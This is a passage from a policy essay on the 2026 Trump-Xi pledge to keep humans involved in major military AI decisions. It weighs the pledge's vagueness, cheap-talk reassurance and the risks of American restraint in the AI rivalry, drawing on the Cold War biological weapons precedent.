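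Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed humans must always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he added that this would not affect the competition between the two countries and that American companies needed to keep their lead. The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account mentions keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, which also reports that Xi and President Biden made a narrower pledge in 2024 about decisions to use nuclear weapons.

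Nobody has explained what counts as a major operation, or whether a commander must approve each strike or only the whole campaign. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has described how anyone would monitor compliance. Even perfect compliance would not remove the fear that leads to preventive war, because people could still decide to use a decisive advantage.

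Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI with Xi but gave no details. At the same press conference he said, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The Chinese economist Cui Fan told the newspaper that the United States seemed to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. Recent American policy fits his description, since the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to chips three days before the summit.

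On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" or trying to change its government. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that he still insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. This is close to the promise Patell and Guest recommend, but they would class it as cheap talk, because the United States gave up nothing by saying it. It may still help, because repeated statements give China a little evidence about American aims, and regular meetings let the United States find out whether China believes them. Military officials from the two countries also met twice in November to discuss crisis communications and unsafe encounters at sea. A warning channel could prevent a mistaken attack after an AI accident, even if it did nothing to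 prevent a deliberate one.

### Whether restraint gives too much away

Many Americans would object that restraint gives up an advantage to a rival that may offer nothing in return. The history of biological weapons supports this objection. President Nixon renounced such weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly expanded its own programme into the largest in the world. Ken Alibek, who helped to run that programme, later recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement, so the American renunciation had not reassured them.

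Patell and Guest reply that restraint would benefit the United States itself by making a very destructive war less likely. The United States would only have to decide that the ability to destroy its rivals was not worth the risk of such a war. They note that during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable, even though this reduced its chances of winning a nuclear war. The United States also lost little through Nixon's decision, because its nuclear weapons could still deter a biological attack.

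Their reply is convincing for measures that leave the United States able to defend itself, such as a promise not to strike first or more congressional control over covert attacks. It is weaker for measures that would slow American research or put American chips in foreign hands. If China then caught up and showed no restraint, the United States would be less able to respond. It could reduce this risk by taking such steps only in exchange for similar Chinese ones, and by keeping them small enough that it could withstand being cheated once. Each government would then need to be able to check what the other had done, which is far harder with AI models than it was with battleships.
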